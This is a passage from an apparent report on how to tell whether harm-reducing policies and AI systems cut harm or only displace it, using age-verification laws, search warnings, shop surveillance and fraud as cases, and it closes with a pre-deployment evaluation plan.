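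In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to measure how state age-verification laws changed searches for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs. They estimated what searches would have been without the laws, based on trends in states that had none. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than this estimate, searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The 2026 journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, reports the same figures.

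Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so 51% and 48.1% are percentages of different bases, and their similarity doesn't show that nearly all the searches moved.

| | Searches without the law | Searches with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 75 | 37 |
| XVideos | 25 | 37 |
| Both | 100 | 74 |

Searches for Pornhub fell by 38, and searches for both sites together fell by 26. The net fall was therefore about two-thirds of what tracking Pornhub searches alone would have shown, as Lang and colleagues also estimate. They caution that the two sites make up only about 40% of the market.

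The researchers registered their hypotheses and main method in advance, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result. They also repeated the analysis with different dates, comparison groups and statistical techniques, producing 3,200 estimates. The direction of the changes for Pornhub and XVideos stayed the same in at least 98% of cases, and VPN searches increased in 81%. The exceptions arose only when they dated the effect from a law's passage instead of the day it came into force.

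The main weakness is that Google infers a searcher's location from their internet address, so a Texan who uses a VPN may appear to be in California or abroad. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) avoided this by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans whose home location was known and whose visits stayed visible when they used a VPN. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites, Brown, Davis and Pope estimated the following.

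| Hours | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 50 | Were already on sites that ignored the laws, and stayed there |
| 30 | Continued on the restricted sites, apparently through VPNs |
| 10 | Moved to sites that ignored the laws |
| 10 | Stopped |

If an evaluator had located visitors by their internet addresses, the restricted sites would have appeared to lose 50 hours and the others to gain 10. The net fall would have appeared to be 40 hours, four times the real one. If the VPN users had appeared to be in states without such laws, their hours would also have been counted in the control group, adding the same error as in the example of the two stores.

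Neither study measured whether the laws achieved their purpose of keeping children away from pornography. Google does not break searches down by age, and the panel contained only adults. The panel also missed private browsing windows. Brown and colleagues found conflicting indirect evidence of the effect on children. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely than those aged 25 to 44 to stop watching, but use fell more on computers in households with children than in households without them. A good estimate of displacement among adults therefore leaves the effect on children uncertain.

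A company that uses AI to restrict its own service sees even less of what users do elsewhere. Google shows warnings when its classifiers recognise a search for child sexual abuse material. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026), an evaluation of a change to these warnings, acknowledges that users may have turned to other search engines or the dark web. Google's search traffic cannot show whether they did. The evaluation also had only three weeks of data from before the change, too little to establish much of a trend.

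### Measures independent of the system's own detection

Even a perfect comparison is of little use if the system changes the share of harm that people detect. An evaluator then needs a measure that would detect the same harm equally well whether the system was on or off.

Published measures of AI systems seldom distinguish displaced harm from reduced harm. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. About 57% assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, and many had little connection to the places where people experience harm. These measures can help a developer find a fault in a model, but they can't show whether the harm moved elsewhere.

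The alternatives are mostly older than AI.

| Measure | Case where it would have helped | What it could have shown | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock counts | Facial recognition in supermarkets | Whether theft fell, or only recorded theft | Violence, and theft at shops that share no figures |
| Surveys of victims | Moderation, scam ads and bank fraud | Whether the same people suffered less harm by any route | Harm that victims do not recognise |
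| Random samples of content | Scam ads | Whether ads became rarer in Taiwan but more common in Malaysia | Scams in private messages |
| Losses pooled across firms | Bank fraud | Whether fraud moved to another bank or type of payment | Losses that victims never report |

A shop can measure its missing stock by subtracting the stock that staff count from the stock it should have. Suppose it starts the year with goods worth £200,000, receives another £900,000 and sells £880,000, all at cost price. It should have £220,000 left, but staff count £205,000, so £15,000 is missing. Some of that loss comes from damage, error or theft by employees. If the log of thefts falls by 40% while the missing stock stays at £15,000, the manager should suspect that staff are recording fewer of the thefts, or that the remaining thieves are taking more. To see whether theft has moved to neighbouring shops, the manager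 would also need their stock counts.

Surveys of victims have the widest reach because they can cover losses through any bank, website or payment method, but they need to be large. If 1% of people lose money to a scam each year, a survey of 10,000 people will find about 100 victims. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 28 victims between two such surveys. The British refund rule's estimated 21% reduction would mean only about 21 fewer victims, so a survey of this size could detect only a much larger change.

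For scam ads, independent reviewers could have extended the random sampling suggested for Japan to countries without advertiser verification. This would have been an outside check on Meta's internal finding that harm moved abroad, and perhaps on how much moved. If banks also matched payments made by the same victim, UK Finance's pooled figures could show how often fraud moved from one bank to another.

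The evaluations in the other two cases needed fewer additions. The largest blood pressure trial already counted kidney injuries and deaths. In Pittsburgh, countywide hospital records of stabbings and shootings could have provided a check on the police figures, and might have revealed violence that moved further than the next block.

### What official guidance asks about displacement

British government guidance already covers most of the method. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guide to evaluation, tells departments to set out how a policy should work, including possible unintended effects, and to estimate what would have happened without it. It also suggests mapping why a policy might fail. The Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) announced a new section on policies for particular places. The government's *Summary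 of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) says evaluators of such policies should consider spillovers and displacement when they define the area to study.

The Magenta Book is the companion to the Treasury's Green Book, which covers the appraisal of policies before the government adopts them. Past editions of the Green Book asked appraisers to allow for displacement, so that a department would not count jobs in one town as a gain if they had moved from another. A department that follows both guides should predict displacement at the start and check for it afterwards.

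When harm may move between groups, an experiment that varies the share of places treated, like the French one, is often better than difference-in-differences. The example of the two stores shows how badly difference-in-differences can fail in that situation. But the Magenta Book's chart for choosing a method recommends an experiment where the groups do not interact, and suggests non-randomised methods, which include difference-in-differences, where people may move between them.

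The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, points out that digital systems are unusually easy to test because a department can control who gets access and when. It suggests randomly choosing who receives a system first, or who is encouraged to use it. It also recommends a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the system has failed and propose reasons. Under its key principles, evaluators should identify unintended consequences and differences between groups, but the principles don't mention displacement by name. A team could follow them all and still consider only the people who use the system or are assessed by it.

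This guidance is for government. A supermarket or bank is free to ignore it, though the methods would work there too.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the companies that run the largest platforms to assess risks at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The duty applies only to risks "in the Union", so it would not cover scam ads that Meta's software redirected from Europe to Malaysia. It is also limited to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it would not cover a hateful community that moved from a large platform to its own small website. The Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study these risks, and that data could reveal harm moving between those platforms within Europe.

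### A plan to fix before deployment

Most of these methods need data from before the system arrives, and all of them are more convincing if the deployer commits to them before seeing the results. A short plan could cover eight points:

1. Name the harm, and list everyone who might bear it, including people outside the organisation.
2. Hold a pre-mortem on displacement. Ask staff to imagine that the count has fallen but the harm has only moved, and to explain where it went.
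3. State what the organisation would do without the system. Liu and colleagues call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual", and it is seldom nothing. A shop might hire another guard, for instance.
4. Choose the places that will get the system, the places where harm might go and distant places for comparison. Where possible, choose at random who gets the system first.
5. Collect at least a year of figures from all three groups, so that Christmas or the summer does not distort the comparison.
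6. Choose at least one measure that does not depend on the system or on the staff who use it.
7. Calculate how much displacement would cancel the expected benefit, and whether the evaluation could detect that much.
8. Set a date for publishing the results, and record every later change to the software or its alert threshold.

The seventh point is there because people often treat "no significant displacement" as proof that there was none. If the expected benefit is 100 fewer thefts, an evaluation that can only detect an increase of 200 or more thefts elsewhere cannot show whether those 100 thefts were prevented or displaced. It is better to work out what an evaluation can detect before paying for it.

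### Obstacles

The figures that would reveal displacement often belong to a competitor, who has little reason to share them. A trade association, an insurer or the police could collect monthly counts from every shop in a town and publish only the totals for each group. Nobody would have to share faces or names, so this would be much less intrusive than a shared watchlist. Shops would still have to record incidents in the same way.

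Checking for displaced harm need not cost much. The Magenta Book says evaluation should be proportionate to what is at stake, so a corner shop with one camera does not need a randomised trial. A chain that already collects incident reports from hundreds of stores can compare the stores nearest to those using an AI system with the rest, at little cost beyond an analyst's time.

Weak statistical power is harder to overcome. Foodstuffs North Island's system avoids an estimated 150 serious incidents a year. Suppose half of them moved to 75 neighbouring shops that each had 24 comparable incidents a year, roughly the Foodstuffs average for harmful events. The shops' combined total would rise from 1,800 to 1,875, but chance alone could easily change it by more than 100 from one year to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, an evaluator would need about five years of data from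 before the system arrived and five years from after. By then the software, the offenders and probably some of the shops would have changed. Following individual offenders would take less time but intrude much more on privacy.

The last obstacle is that the deployer may not want to know whether harm was reduced or only displaced. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) observes that even academic researchers who build AI for public benefit often treat deployment as the "finish line", because their field does not consistently reward rigorous evaluation of what happens next. A company that has announced a fall in incidents has even less reason to check whether they moved to the shop next door. An insurer that covers both shops has more reason to check, because it saves nothing when a theft moves from one to the other. It could limit premium discounts to systems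 that reduce losses across all the shops it covers.
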